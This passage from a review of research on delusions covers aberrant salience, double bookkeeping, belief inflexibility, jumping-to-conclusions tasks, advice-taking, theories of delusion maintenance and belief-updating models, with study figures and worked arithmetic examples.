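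Hallucinations have been uncommon in reported cases of AI-associated delusion, so a low threshold for hallucinating is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Forgetting whether an idea came from oneself, a document or the chatbot is a better candidate, though studies of memory for words can't show how often this happens in long conversations.

### When ordinary things seem full of meaning

People can also lose touch with reality without mistaking where an experience came from. David saw and remembered the towels correctly, but he wrongly took the way his wife had folded them as a sign that she was having an affair.

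The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that psychosis often starts with this sense of meaning, which he called aberrant salience. Something is salient when it grabs attention and influences what a person thinks and does. According to Kapur, the chemical messenger dopamine normally helps to make things that matter salient, such as a sign of danger or reward. If the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, a passing car or a stranger's cough may seem important for no reason. *Aberrant salience relationship with first rank symptoms* connects this with what Jaspers called the "delusional atmosphere", in which the whole world seems subtly and uncannily changed. A delusion is then the person's attempt to explain why everything seems so significant. If strangers keep coughing as she walks past, and each cough seems to be about her, she may be relieved to conclude that they are signalling to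 one another.

Manfred Spitzer had a similar idea before Kapur. *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia* quotes his 1995 argument that researchers should stop asking how somebody arrives at a false statement and ask how the process of giving things significance becomes disturbed. He pointed to amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels and can produce psychotic symptoms.

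Several findings support this idea. *Longitudinal alterations in motivational salience processing in ultra-high-risk subjects for psychosis* cites an experiment in which patients with prominent delusions, compared with patients without delusions, rated irrelevant stimuli as more likely to bring a reward. People at very high risk of psychosis also gave more weight to irrelevant features than healthy people did, and those who gave them the most weight tended to have more severe abnormal beliefs. These findings are linked more directly to delusions than most research on source monitoring is.

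Dopamine is thought to signal "reward prediction error", the difference between the reward a person expected and the one she got. If she expects €2 and receives €5, the error is +3, and if she receives nothing, it is −2. On Kapur's account, dopamine released at random should corrupt this signal. *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?* reports brain scans of 78 patients and 43 healthy people playing a game for money. As a group, the patients responded to these errors much as the healthy people did, but patients with more severe delusions had weaker responses in several regions. This counts against the simple idea that delusions come from an overactive error signal. It may be compatible with a noisier signal, because random bursts of dopamine could mask the response to real surprises.

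Aberrant salience belongs to the second part of the working definition of epistemic instability, in which a person's confidence moves further than the evidence warrants. A cough is about as likely whether or not strangers are plotting, so hearing one should barely change a person's confidence that they are. But if the cough seems significant to her, she may treat it as strong evidence of a plot. Aberrant salience could explain why she wants an explanation, but not why she settles on one that nobody else finds credible.

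### Living in two realities

The failures described so far involve confusing what is real with what is imagined. Yet some patients with schizophrenia seem to keep their delusions remarkably separate from everyday life. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed that patients who believed they were emperors or popes would "engage, for the most part, in quite banal work" around the hospital. No patient who believed he was a general tried to command anyone. Bleuler called this double-entry bookkeeping, because the patients seemed to keep one account of the delusional world and another of the everyday one.

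*Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* describes a more recent example, a hospital patient who claimed that the nurses were trying to poison him but gladly ate the food they served. If he had simply lost the boundary between the real and the imagined, he should have refused the food, but he evidently still knew how to act as if it was safe.

His behavior could have more ordinary explanations. Hungry people take risks, and people without any illness often act against their beliefs, as smokers do. Philosophers who deny that delusions are beliefs could say that he never really believed the food was poisoned. But his apparent lack of conflict is harder to explain as hunger or weakness of will. According to *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, patients often seem to experience the shared world and the private one as separate realities that don't compete. The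 private world can seem so immediately real to them that it needs no confirmation.

Clinicians based this picture mostly on individual patients until *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023) reported interviews with 25 people with schizophrenia about their experience of a double reality. Such interviews can describe the experience in detail, but 25 patients are too few to establish how common it is.

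Double bookkeeping makes it difficult to say whether someone's reality boundaries have blurred. A clinician who asked the patient about the nurses would conclude that he could not tell a real threat from an imaginary one, while a clinician who watched him eat might conclude that he could. The patient may not care what a laboratory test of his lunch shows, since he eats it anyway. Not everyone with a delusion shows this pattern. People with delusional disorder, who have lasting delusions without most other features of schizophrenia, are more likely to look for proof and to act on what they believe. Carl does this when he questions his wife about her evenings, because he treats the affair as a fact about the world they share.

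## Why does counterevidence fail to change a delusion?

A patient insisted that his own hand belonged to his doctor. When the doctor asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, the patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm, and since the doctor had three arms, he must have three hands. Flores also describes a woman who believed that an acquaintance was in love with her. He told her on the phone that he could barely remember who she was, but she still believed it.

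Both patients noticed the counterevidence. The man even gave a valid argument, though from a premise that nobody else would accept. Psychologists have often suspected that people with delusions have a general fault in reasoning, such as deciding too quickly or clinging to their first idea, but tests designed to detect such a fault support this idea less than its popularity suggests.

### Questions about the delusion itself

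Belief flexibility is the ability to consider that one may be mistaken and to entertain other explanations. The most direct way to test it is an interview. A psychologist might ask Carl, the jealous husband, whether he could be mistaken, how he would react if a detective followed his wife for a month and found nothing, and whether anything else could explain what he has noticed. In the version that *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions* describes, Carl would rate the chance that he is mistaken from 0 to 100. His reaction to the detective's report would count as flexible if he became less sure or gave up the belief, and as inflexible if he ignored the report or rejected it as irrelevant.

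People can admit that their delusion might be mistaken and still not expect counterevidence to sway them. In *Metacognitive training for delusions (MCTd)*, a trial with Chinese patients, 57% of those on the waiting list admitted at the start that they might be mistaken, but only 14% said that hypothetical counterevidence would sway them. Patients seem to find it even harder to think of other explanations. *Belief Revision and Delusions* (Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues, 2012) cites a study in which 76 of 100 patients could think of no alternative to their delusion, 21 thought of one and three thought of two.

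*Associations between belief inflexibility and dimensions of delusions* (Zhu, Sun and So, 2018) combined 16 studies of 1,065 people to see which aspects of a delusion are linked to inflexibility. It reports the strength of each link as Hedges' g, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* (Samson, Livet and colleagues, 2024), an umbrella review, or review of meta-analyses, later graded the quality of this evidence. It gave higher grades for large samples, precise and consistent results, checks for unpublished studies, and attention to other factors that might explain a link.

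| Aspect of the delusion | Link with inflexibility (g) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | 0.45 | Moderate to high |
| Conviction | 0.68 | Moderate to high |
| Preoccupation | 0.27 | Moderate |
| Distress | 0.20 | Moderate |

Inflexible patients are therefore more certain of their delusions but only slightly more distressed by them. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* found a similar pattern in 74 people. Emotional problems predicted how severe and distressing the delusions were, but not how convinced people were of them. Only a measure of belief updating was related to conviction, and that link fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

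But the figure for conviction is probably too high. Asking Carl whether he could be mistaken is nearly the same as asking how sure he is, so we should expect a strong link between the two answers. Samson and colleagues note this overlap, and report that the link with conviction was large when researchers used interviews but only small to medium when they used a task unrelated to the delusion. The evidence for that comparison is weak, though, and Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods for overall severity.

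### A drawing that turns out to be a mermaid

The unrelated task measures a bias against disconfirmatory evidence. In Moritz and Woodward's version, participants see a few fragments of a drawing and rate how plausible several interpretations are. They rate the same interpretations again as more fragments appear, until the drawing is complete. One drawing is of a mermaid. At first it could be a fish or a seal, but it never looks much like a person in winter clothing, which is another of the options.

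The fish rating is the important one because it shows how far a person has responded to the new fragments. Someone who lowers it from 8 out of 10 to only 5, rather than to 2, has held on to an idea that the drawing now rules out. Patients with schizophrenia lowered such ratings less than healthy people and other psychiatric patients did.

But the same patients raised their ratings of the mermaid as much as healthy people did. Kaliuzhna and colleagues argue that the patients must have noticed the new evidence and changed their minds. The patients had poor concentration and up to nine interpretations to rate, so they may simply have found the right one and paid little attention to the rest. A later experiment by Woodward and colleagues found the bias only for interpretations that people already held strongly.

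People who fail to revise a belief may still want more information. Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024), in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, tested this with blurred pictures of social situations that became clearer step by step. Participants could skip the later pictures. Those with more positive schizotypy (mild traits resembling delusions and hallucinations) revised their beliefs less, but their interest in further information was intact. This suggests that they have difficulty using the evidence. But participants had no reason to fear the next picture, whereas Carl might dread finding out where his wife has been.

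Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan found only eight studies of the bias in people who have delusions (*Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*). People with schizophrenia and current delusions did worse than comparison groups, with differences ranging from small-to-medium to medium-to-large. But Samson and colleagues rated this evidence as poor or poor-to-moderate in quality, because the samples were small, the results were imprecise and nobody had accounted for other differences between the groups.

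### Deciding after two beads or two fish

The beads task is the best-known test of hasty decisions. A participant sees two jars, one with 85% black beads and 15% white, the other with the reverse. The experimenter hides the jars and draws beads from one of them, asking after each bead whether the participant can tell which jar the beads are coming from. Psychologists call deciding after one or two beads "jumping to conclusions". They suspect that people who do this would also accept a delusional idea too readily.

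Patients with psychosis decide earlier on average. *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) found a medium difference between them and healthy people (g = 0.52). Among people with psychosis, those who jumped to conclusions had about 1.5 times the odds of having delusions. But the number of beads they wanted to see was almost unrelated to how severe the delusions were (r = −0.09, not significant). A newer meta-analysis, *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), covered 42 studies and 7,604 people. People with current delusions were hastier than the general population, but hastiness had no meaningful relationship with scores on delusional ideation questionnaires in any group.

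Hasty decisions may also be partly due to how researchers run the task. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* mentions 35 studies. Only three clearly reported the testing conditions for patients and healthy people, and 13 gave no information about them. Patients also misunderstand the instructions more often than healthy people do. Some researchers use two ponds of fish instead of jars of beads to make the task easier to follow.

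In *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, Pytlik, Soll and colleagues (2020) asked 300 patients with psychotic disorders and 51 healthy people to decide which of two ponds a series of fish came from. One pond had 80% orange fish and 20% blue, and the other had the reverse. All the fish caught so far stayed on the screen, and after each one participants said whether they could decide on a pond and how likely each pond was. Of the patients, 53% decided after one or two fish, compared with 41% of the healthy group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients who decided sooner were not significantly more convinced of their delusions either (r = −0.097 between conviction and the number of fish they wanted to see).

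Deciding after two orange fish is not even unreasonable. Each orange fish is four times as likely to come from the mostly orange pond, so starting from even odds:

After one orange fish: odds of 4 to 1, or 80%

After two orange fish: odds of 16 to 1, or 94%

Participants underestimated the strength of the evidence. On average, patients put the probability at 67% after one fish and 71% after two, and healthy people put it at 67% and 73%. Participants who decided early were therefore not necessarily certain. Someone may name a pond because little depends on the answer, which is very different from being sure for years that one's neighbours are plotting.

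The null result does not show that patients and healthy people are equally hasty, because the data are also compatible with patients having three times the odds of a hasty decision. The healthy group was small because the comparison was added to a therapy trial. Even so, the study had a 96% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Dudley and colleagues report. Patients were about as hasty as in earlier studies, but healthy people were three or four times as likely to decide early as healthy people in studies with beads. Two other studies with this version of the fish task found similar rates in healthy people, 42% and 44%.

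Pytlik and colleagues suggest that healthy people were less cautious because they kept seeing fish after deciding, whereas a decision in the beads task ends the trial. Being asked for probabilities may also have encouraged them to guess. If such details can largely remove the difference between patients and healthy people, hastiness on the beads task is unlikely to be a basic cause of delusions.

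Hastiness could at best explain why someone adopts a delusion, not why she keeps it, because people who decide quickly can also change their minds quickly. Kaliuzhna and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people guessed which jar beads were drawn from. When a bead of the other colour appeared, patients with delusions gave up their guess more readily than healthy people did.

### Taking advice from a stranger

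People with delusions often dismiss what relatives, friends and doctors tell them about the delusion. Kaliuzhna and colleagues tested whether they dismiss other people's opinions in general. Thirty patients with schizophrenia, all but two of whom had at least mild delusions, and 30 healthy people guessed the dates of 35 events, such as Marilyn Monroe's death. They then saw each question again, this time with someone else's guess, and gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

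weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first answers 1950, reads another person's answer of 1970 and settles on 1958 has moved 8 of the 20 years towards that advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. Healthy people gave the advice an average weight of 0.39, and patients gave it 0.54. Patients adopted the other person's answer outright 45% of the time, compared with 28% for healthy people. Patients with more severe delusions tended to follow the advice more, the opposite of what a general inability to revise beliefs would predict.

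Following the advice was also sensible, because it was off by only about 12 years on average, while healthy people's first guesses were off by 28 years and patients' by 30. After reading the advice, both groups were off by about 16 years. If anything, healthy people gave too much weight to their own guesses.

A wrong guess about Marilyn Monroe is easy to give up, because participants were not very sure of their first answers (they rated their confidence at about 2 out of 5) and nothing in their lives depended on being right. When participants were confident, patients still gave the advice slightly more weight than healthy people did (0.24 against 0.09), but the difference was not significant, and only 15 patients and 17 healthy people had enough confident answers to include.

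Kaliuzhna and colleagues think patients may give too much weight to information they have just received, or lose track of which ideas are their own. Either would make them easier to mislead about ordinary matters, even if they are too stubborn about a delusion.

### Why delusions last

These tests measure how people respond to evidence on a particular day, but delusions can last for years. In *On the fixed nature of delusions*, Chapman, Corlett and colleagues propose describing fixity in terms of conviction, incorrigibility, persistence and stability, because "fixed" alone is too vague. Theories of delusion have also focused more on how delusions begin than on why they persist. In *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) found 74 accounts that propose some reason for persistence, only two of which were mainly about it. They sort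 the accounts into six overlapping perspectives.

Suppose the woman who concluded that coughing strangers were signalling to one another is called Irene. According to accounts based on associative learning, her conclusion ends a frightening confusion, and the relief rewards her for believing it. She then starts taking back streets to avoid strangers, so she never learns that they would have ignored her. Fear normally fades when its trigger repeatedly proves harmless, a process called extinction. Corlett and colleagues suggest that in delusions, faulty brain signals keep bringing the belief to mind without disproving it, and that each reminder stores the belief again more firmly. However, researchers don't know when a reminder strengthens a memory and when it helps to weaken one.

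The 25 cognitive-behavioural accounts, the largest group, include relief, avoidance and the reasoning biases that the tests above try to measure. They also include Irene's existing beliefs about herself and other people. If she has long thought of herself as weak and of others as hostile, a plot against her will seem plausible. She may also worry about the plot for hours, think it is safer to be suspicious, or have few beliefs about being safe that could counter her belief in the plot.

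On motivational accounts, the delusion meets a need, such as control, self-esteem, a sense of direction or belonging. It may become part of Irene's identity, so that giving it up would feel like losing part of herself. Some of these accounts compare the harm from two mistakes. Suppose that ignoring a real plot would cause her 100 units of harm and guarding against an imaginary one would cause 5. Guarding would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a plot was above 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%. This explains why she might take precautions but not why she is certain there is a plot.

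Delusions often lead people to lose their jobs and relationships, so it also seems odd to say that they meet needs. Lincoln and colleagues reply that Irene can hardly foresee these losses at the start, when the relief is immediate. Later, giving up the belief might harm her even more than keeping it.

Bayesian accounts describe the brain as constantly predicting sensory input and correcting its predictions when they are wrong. How much it corrects them depends on how reliable it judges the prediction and the new information to be. At first, Irene's brain relies too little on its ordinary expectations, so harmless coughs keep surprising her, and a plot would explain them. On some accounts, her brain then gives this high-level belief in a plot too much weight, and the belief influences what she perceives, so even a friendly nod looks like a signal. Researchers use mathematical models of belief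 updating to try to explain how the same person can rely too little on some expectations and too much on others.

Lincoln and colleagues object that these accounts don't explain why only some people develop such firm beliefs, or why the fault doesn't distort many more of their beliefs. Patients with Capgras delusion sometimes briefly realise that there is no impostor. If high-level beliefs influenced perception so strongly, this realisation should make the person they suspected seem familiar again, but the delusion usually returns.

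Neurobiological accounts mostly begin with dopamine, which may explain why the coughs first seemed significant to Irene. They add less about why she still believes in the plot years later. Spitzer proposed that the longer a delusion lasts, the more the brain builds it into its maps of events. Even if the original chemical disturbance ended, ordinary anxiety about changing one's whole view of the world might then be enough to stop the brain from reorganising those maps.

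Social accounts begin with exclusion or mistreatment, which can make a person mistrust others. As Irene withdraws, she loses the people who might have corrected her. This overlaps with the motivational idea that people with persecutory delusions resist others' influence and so provoke real rejection. If Irene accuses her neighbours and they start to avoid her, she gains real evidence that they are against her. But withdrawal can't explain why delusions persist in people who still see many others, and fear is unlikely to explain why someone keeps believing that he is a great inventor.

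Lincoln and colleagues combine the six perspectives into a framework with five stages. Genes, hardship and other risk factors make a person vulnerable. The person then has a strange or ambiguous experience, looks for an explanation and adopts a delusional one. The consequences of the delusion help to maintain it. Some vulnerabilities make strange experiences more likely. Others make an unlikely explanation easier to accept, influence whether the delusion is about persecution or greatness, or make it harder to revise. Relief comes at once, while isolation and the shame of having been wrong build up over months, so what sustains a delusion in its first week may differ from what sustains it ten years later.

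The framework is more plausible than any of the six perspectives by itself, but a theory with so many parts can fit almost any patient. Most of the parts correlate with delusions, but the proposed interactions between them are largely untested. Lincoln and colleagues say nobody has shown that reducing any of the proposed reasoning deficits markedly changes how long delusions last. They also admit that the framework can't adequately explain why the same delusion often returns after a patient has recovered, and that no existing model satisfactorily explains what happens when counterevidence challenges a delusion.

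### Can a general fault produce a single delusion?

Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and others developed the two-factor theory, which explains separately where a delusion's content comes from and why the person doesn't reject it. A man with Capgras delusion, for example, believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. The part of his brain that recognises faces may have become disconnected from the system that produces an emotional response, so she looks right but feels like a stranger. This first factor explains why he thinks of an impostor, but not why he goes on believing in one. Many amputees feel their missing limb without believing that it is still there, and the emotional response to faces can also weaken without producing a delusion. The theory therefore adds a second factor, a failure to use new evidence to revise the belief. Coltheart and colleagues attribute this failure to damage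 in the right frontal part of the brain.

If this failure were general, however, the man would also be unable to abandon other false beliefs, and would still believe the shop was open after finding it closed. Yet some people have one delusion and otherwise reason normally, and the patients in the advice-taking study readily gave up wrong answers. Healthy people also cling to some beliefs against the evidence, so Lincoln and colleagues doubt that maintaining a delusion requires a pronounced deficit.

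A mild general bias could still do more damage to one belief than to the rest. Suppose that the man starts with even odds that his wife is an impostor. Every day she remembers something that only his wife would know, which is four times as likely if she is not an impostor. Every day she also feels like a stranger, which he takes to be three times as likely if she is one. If he weighs the counterevidence correctly, his odds change each day by a factor of 3 ÷ 4. If he is biased and treats it as only twice as likely, they change by 3 ÷ 2. After ten days:

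Correct weighing: (3 ÷ 4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.06, or about 5% confidence

Biased weighing: (3 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 58, or about 98% confidence

Now suppose that he also has an ordinary false belief, with the same daily counterevidence but no strange feeling to support it. Even with the bias, his odds halve every day, and after ten days his confidence is about 0.1%. A bias that barely affects his other beliefs has made him almost certain that his wife is an impostor. (The calculation treats each day's feeling as fresh evidence, although the same damage produces it every time. Counting it again each day is a further mistake.)

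A general bias can therefore contribute to a single delusion, but only if something else singles out that belief. In this example, the strange feeling does so. The bias becomes unnecessary if the man avoids enough counterevidence. If he stops talking to his wife, he no longer hears her memories, and his odds on the delusion triple every day even though he would have weighed those memories correctly.

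If the bias is real, it should show up faintly in tasks unrelated to the delusion. The mermaid task may have detected something like this, though the evidence is weak. The advice-taking study found the opposite. Therapy offers another test. According to Samson and colleagues, a training programme that teaches patients about their reasoning biases improves their symptoms more than it reduces the biases. Either the tests can't detect the change in reasoning, or the programme helps in some other way.

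## Can beliefs be too changeable and too fixed at once?

Kaliuzhna and colleagues found that patients with schizophrenia followed a stranger's advice about dates more than healthy people did, and many other experiments suggest that patients change their minds too easily. Yet their delusions hardly change. Researchers have tried to explain this with mathematical models of how much people learn from each new piece of evidence. The models show how someone could be too changeable and too fixed at once, but evidence that delusions work this way is mixed.

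### How far should one surprise move a belief?

Most of these models build on a simple rule:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate, usually between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error (the outcome minus what the person expected) by which the belief moves. Suppose that Nadia is playing a card game and believes that the red deck has a 0.9 chance of winning, but it loses. A loss counts as 0, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9:

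Learning rate of 0.1: 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.81

Learning rate of 0.6: 0.9 + 0.6 × (−0.9) = 0.36

At the lower rate, Nadia still expects the red deck to win, but at the higher rate a single loss convinces her that it will probably lose next time.

Either learning rate could be right. If the red deck still wins nine times out of ten, the loss was noise and Nadia should barely react. If the dealer has swapped the decks, she should change her mind quickly. The best rate therefore depends on volatility, meaning how often the underlying odds change.

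Tom, who had seen ninety of a hundred trains run on time, has the same problem. He was right to stay confident after five late trains in a row, provided that the line itself had not changed. But if 90% of trains are punctual and delays are independent, five in a row will be late only once in 100,000 times. Suppose Tom had thought there was a 1% chance that a new timetable had made half of all trains late. After the five late trains, he should compare:

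New timetable: 0.01 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.00031

Old timetable: 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00001

He should now be about 97% confident that the timetable has changed, in which case he can infer little about the next train from the ninety punctual ones. He would be too stubborn if he never considered that the line might change, and too changeable if he suspected a new timetable after every late train.

Researchers mostly use two kinds of model to describe how people tell volatility from noise. In the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, a person has beliefs at several levels. Nadia has a belief about how often each deck wins and a higher-level belief about how volatile the game is. The more volatile she thinks it is, the faster she learns about the decks. Researchers fit the model to her choices to estimate how volatile she expected the game to be at the start, how strongly her belief about volatility affects her learning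 about the decks, and how quickly she revises that belief. The last of these is hard to estimate reliably.

The Hierarchical Gaussian Filter assumes that the odds drift gradually, whereas change-point models assume that they jump. In a change-point model, Nadia's learning rate depends on how likely it is that the odds have just changed and how uncertain she is about her current belief:

learning rate = probability of a change + uncertainty × (1 − probability of a change)

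If her uncertainty is 0.2 and the probability of a change is 0.05, her learning rate is 0.24. If a big surprise raises the probability of a change to 0.9, her learning rate rises to 0.92. How far a surprise raises this probability depends partly on the "hazard rate", how often she thinks changes happen in general.

Expecting too much change can't by itself explain a delusion. Suppose Nadia is certain that the red deck is the best now but thinks there is a 40% chance that this will change before the next card. She can then be only 60% confident that it will still be the best when she draws that card. Someone who expects this much change should never stay sure of anything for long, but people with delusions can stay sure for years.

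### Evidence for too much change

*Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* (Katthagen, Fromm and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that fitted belief-updating models to patients with psychosis and to people with milder unusual beliefs. It concludes that patients generally fail to settle on stable beliefs because they mistake noise for real change.

One of these studies, by Rick Adams and colleagues in 2018, compared 79 people who had schizophrenia or delusions with 146 healthy people. In a version of the beads task, participants rated how likely it was that the beads came from each jar, updating their ratings after every bead. The jar never changed, so a bead of the unexpected colour was due to chance. Patients changed their ratings more than healthy people did after such a bead, and less after a bead that fitted what they already thought. Their ratings were also noisier, following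 less consistently from the beliefs that the study's model attributed to them, especially in patients with lower IQs.

Other researchers have studied paranoia with games in which the best choice changes. In *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) had people choose among three decks that initially won 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. When a player had picked the best deck in nine out of ten turns, the decks swapped odds. Halfway through, the odds moved closer together without warning, to 80%, 40% and 20%. According to Katthagen and colleagues, the 27 people with high paranoia expected more volatility at the start than the 77 with low paranoia, and this expectation influenced their learning more. But the expectation also had more influence in people who were more depressed or anxious, so this effect may not be specific to paranoia.

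The more paranoid players often switched decks even after a win. A high learning rate alone would not explain this, because a win should make the chosen deck more attractive. They must have expected the odds to change before the next turn or chosen partly at random.

*Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis*, an early version of a 2021 study by Praveen Suthaharan and colleagues, describes a similar game in which players chose among three possible collaborators instead of decks. More paranoid people again switched more after winning, with both decks and people. In the full study of 193 people with high paranoia and 793 with low paranoia, those who initially expected more volatility also endorsed more conspiracy theories and more false beliefs about vaccines. This is surprising if such beliefs are as resistant to evidence as they seem, because people who expect constant change should find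 it hard to commit to any theory.

Paranoid and non-paranoid delusion-like beliefs may go with different learning faults, according to *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*. If a man is ill whenever he eats prawns, and is ill again after eating prawns with rice, he has little reason to blame the rice, because the prawns already explain his illness. Psychologists call this "blocking". People who were more convinced of non-paranoid delusion-like beliefs learned abnormally about redundant cues like the rice, but normally about a comparison cue. Paranoid people learned abnormally about both, and also switched too often in a game with changing odds. There may therefore be no single learning fault behind all delusions.

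### Evidence for too little change

In 2019 Baker and colleagues used a version of the beads task that penalised participants for drawing more beads and for choosing the wrong jar. Once the researchers adjusted for the severity of delusions, the 24 patients seemed to decide earlier than the 21 healthy people, but differences in socio-economic status explained this. Patients with more severe delusions drew more beads. According to the researchers' model, these patients gave too much weight to the opinion formed from the first few beads, so each later bead changed their minds less and they needed more beads to become confident. The relationship with delusions remained after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability, socio-economic status and how well people understood the task.

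This may partly explain why studies seem to contradict one another, since the features that distinguish patients from healthy people need not be the ones that accompany delusions. Katthagen and colleagues conclude that patients as a group have unstable beliefs, and that relying too heavily on earlier beliefs may be specific to delusions. But the second conclusion depends largely on Baker's 24 patients.

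Nassar and colleagues tested 94 patients and 33 healthy people in 2021 with a game about a hidden helicopter. The helicopter drops bags that scatter around its position, and players predict where the next bag will land. The helicopter usually stays put, but sometimes it moves somewhere else entirely. Compared with healthy people, patients more often ignored the latest bag or moved their prediction all the way to it, and less often moved it part of the way.

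Changing a belief too much or too little makes predictions worse. Suppose a helicopter drops bags that land at 46, 55, 49 and 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average, about 51, is a sensible guess at the helicopter's position. A player who always moves to the latest bag will guess 53, and a player who never moves from the first bag will guess 46. Someone who does each half the time has an average learning rate of 0.5, which looks unremarkable even though they have learned badly throughout.

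Nassar and colleagues simulated players who simply expected the helicopter to move too often, which should make them overreact to large surprises. The simulation didn't fit patients or healthy people. The model that fitted best included a tendency to perseverate, or repeat the previous prediction whatever had just happened. This tendency distinguished patients from healthy people more than anything else in the model did, but it was related to patients' general cognitive ability and not to the severity of their symptoms.

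In *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder*, Fromm, Wieland and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 19 patients and 40 healthy people as they played the helicopter game. The two groups had similar average learning rates, but patients had a lower rate just after the helicopter had moved (0.75, compared with 0.84 in healthy people). If a bag landed 50 units from their prediction, patients would move their next prediction by 37.5 units and healthy people by 42. Patients were therefore only slightly too slow to update, and their predictions were far less fixed than a delusion.

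The scans suggested that patients' brains registered the probability of a change less strongly, particularly in regions involved in vision and movement. Patients also used this probability less in their predictions, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for verbal memory and processing speed. Fromm and colleagues found no direct evidence that patients overestimated volatility in general. Overall inaccuracy in the game predicted more delusional ideas even after the researchers controlled for those abilities, but this association only just reached significance.

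People may hold on to early beliefs too long even if they don't have a psychotic disorder. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis proneness*, Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024) showed 90 volunteers sequences of up to ten spots, described as footballs kicked by one of two players with poor aim. The players had a 10% chance of swapping between kicks, and participants had to say who had kicked the last ball. They should have given more weight to later balls, because an earlier one might have come from the other player.

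The 18 volunteers most prone to psychosis gave less weight to the last two balls than the 18 least prone did. They also adjusted less when a change was likely or when they should have been uncertain. Their pupils, which usually widen at surprising evidence, reacted less too. Murphy and colleagues describe these volunteers' early beliefs as "sticky". But the differences were small, and the difference in adjustment was no longer significant without one volunteer with a past drug-induced psychosis.

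The same patients may hold on to some ideas too long and drop others too readily, according to *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*. It used factor analysis, which finds measures that tend to go together, on the patients' tests and questionnaires. Patients who kept accepting explanations that new facts had made implausible also tended to switch answers more often in a version of the fish task. These measures formed the "belief updating" factor, the only one of four linked to conviction, though the link was not quite significant after correction.

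This support is weaker than it seems because the factor also included a general tendency to rate explanations as plausible, so generous or careless ratings may have contributed to it. Patients who switched frequently also tended to have poorer general cognitive ability. The factor was unrelated to how convinced patients were of unusual beliefs on a broader questionnaire.

### Does it depend on the stage of illness?

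These findings could fit together if people's beliefs are too changeable early in psychosis and become too fixed later. *Models of persecutory delusions* raises the possibility that people's reliance on prior beliefs changes as the disorder develops. Irene, for example, may have gone from being surprised by every stranger's cough to dismissing whatever conflicted with her belief in a plot.

This fits how many delusions seem to develop, but none of the studies above followed people from one stage to the next, and their results don't follow the expected order. Murphy and colleagues found sticky beliefs in people without a current psychotic disorder, whose beliefs should have been too changeable, while Adams and colleagues found changeable beliefs in people with established schizophrenia. The tasks differed, so these results don't rule out an effect of stage, but there is little direct evidence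 for one.

### Could the brain jump between stable states?

Neuroscientists call a pattern of brain activity an "attractor" if the brain tends to settle into it and return to it after a small disturbance. The brain's activity is like a ball resting in a valley, and the valley is the attractor. Suppose one valley represents the belief that beads are coming from the first jar, and the next valley the belief that they are coming from the second. After a weak push the ball rolls back, but a stronger push sends it over the ridge into the other valley. Someone whose beliefs worked like this would ignore weak evidence and overreact to stronger evidence.

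This fits both the all-or-nothing predictions in the helicopter game and the findings of Adams and colleagues, whose patients reacted little to expected beads and strongly to unexpected ones. But researchers disagree about what is wrong with the valleys. *A Dynamical Systems Hypothesis of Schizophrenia* proposes that neurons fire too slowly to keep activity stable, which makes the valleys shallow and could explain poor memory and distractibility. Murphy and colleagues think the valleys may be too deep in people prone to psychosis, so that early beliefs are hard to escape. Unless researchers can predict whose valleys will be shallow and whose deep, they can use attractors to explain almost any result.

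*Everything is connected* explains that the same behaviour could also come from uncertainty about how the world works. If a patient is unsure how much the colour of a bead reveals about the jar, an expected bead will hardly affect his belief. If he is also unsure whether the jar has stayed the same, an unexpected bead may persuade him that it has changed. We therefore can't tell from the all-or-nothing pattern alone which explanation is right. The pattern also isn't consistently associated with delusions. In some studies, patients with worse delusions react more to unexpected information; in others, they resist new information more; and often there is no relationship.

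### Are the tasks measuring something else?

Some patients may simply find the games difficult. A player who is tired or confused will sometimes abandon a winning deck by mistake, and in a model this may look like a belief that the odds keep changing. In an earlier study that Katthagen and colleagues review, a model in which players inferred when the odds had reversed fitted 22 of 24 healthy people but only 13 of 24 unmedicated patients. Its estimates of how often the other 11 patients expected a reversal might not mean much.

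Kreis, Biegler and colleagues (2021), in *Overestimation of volatility in schizophrenia and autism?*, reduced the guesswork by telling participants that the source of the beads would change in about half of the 20-bead sequences, which works out to about a 4% chance of a change per bead. They found no significant difference in estimated volatility between 21 patients with schizophrenia and 46 people without a diagnosis. But the median estimate was much higher in patients (0.40, compared with 0.11), so the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

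Across all participants, including a group with autism, people with higher estimates had poorer visual working memory, and their answers fitted the model less well. Kreis and colleagues suggest that some participants may have misunderstood the instructions and thought there was a 50% chance of a change after every bead. Anyone who believed this would have had good reason to react strongly to each new colour.

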